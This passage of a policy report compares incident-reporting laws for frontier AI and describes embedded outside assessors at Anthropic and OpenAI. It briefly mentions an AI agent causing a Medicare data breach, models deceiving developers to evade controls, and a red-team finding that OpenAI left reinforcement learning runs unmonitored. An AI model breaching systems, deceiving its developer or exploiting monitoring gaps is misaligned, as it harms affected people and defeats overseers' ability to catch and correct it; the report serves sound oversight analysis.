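OpenAI's framework is voluntary. A government designing a compulsory system has to decide who must report, to whom, and whether near misses count. These are among the seven design choices that Wei and Heim (2025) identify in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on incidents involving the most capable models. The EU and California laws are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

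| | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
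| New York | Safety incidents involving frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice. Developers that don't sign it must still report without undue delay under the AI Act. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the limits as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both limits run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A five-day limit would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by about 17 August, but it would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

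Probably none of these laws covered the breach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune in September that the American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover" the incidents known by then.

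The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover an internal evaluation. However, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might reply that a live government website counts as real-world conditions. The German wiki case would be harder to bring under the European rules, since it involved no obvious security breach or measurable harm.

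Medical device rules also cover dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. The California law may not require a developer to report that its agent nearly caused a death.

Under California's rules and the European code, developers do not have to investigate ordinary complaints from users. California's emergency office must give the public a way to report critical incidents. It must review the reports that developers send, but can choose whether to review those from the public. The European code suggests that developers look for incidents in press coverage and social media posts, and tell users where they can report. The deadline starts when a developer "discovers" an incident, so it may never start if the developer dismisses a true report as user error.

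The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. If a developer has a 20% chance of being caught concealing an incident, California's $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $200,000, which is trivial for a large AI company. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which adds an expected cost of $120 million at the same odds. Lawsuits and lost customers may matter more than California's fine, and state officials can also use other laws. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face attack, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence.

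Most of what developers report will stay out of public view. The European reports go to the authorities, and California exempts its reports from public records requests, though it will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed. But a hospital or a programmer who wants to know whether others have had the same problem will have to rely on the press, the databases and whatever the developer chooses to publish.

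### Assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

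OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements avoid one weakness of a developer's own disclosures, since the developer no longer decides alone which findings become public. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes.

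Redactions can also remove the evidence readers would most want to check. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers must take METR's conclusion largely on trust. METR was still able to tell readers about this limitation and to say that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

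OpenAI offers one good example of a company acting on outsiders' findings. Before the November agreements, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several gaps, including that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

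Assessors with this much access could also audit a random sample of closed complaints, using the session logs to see what share described a real fault. A company could publish that percentage without revealing anything about how its models work.
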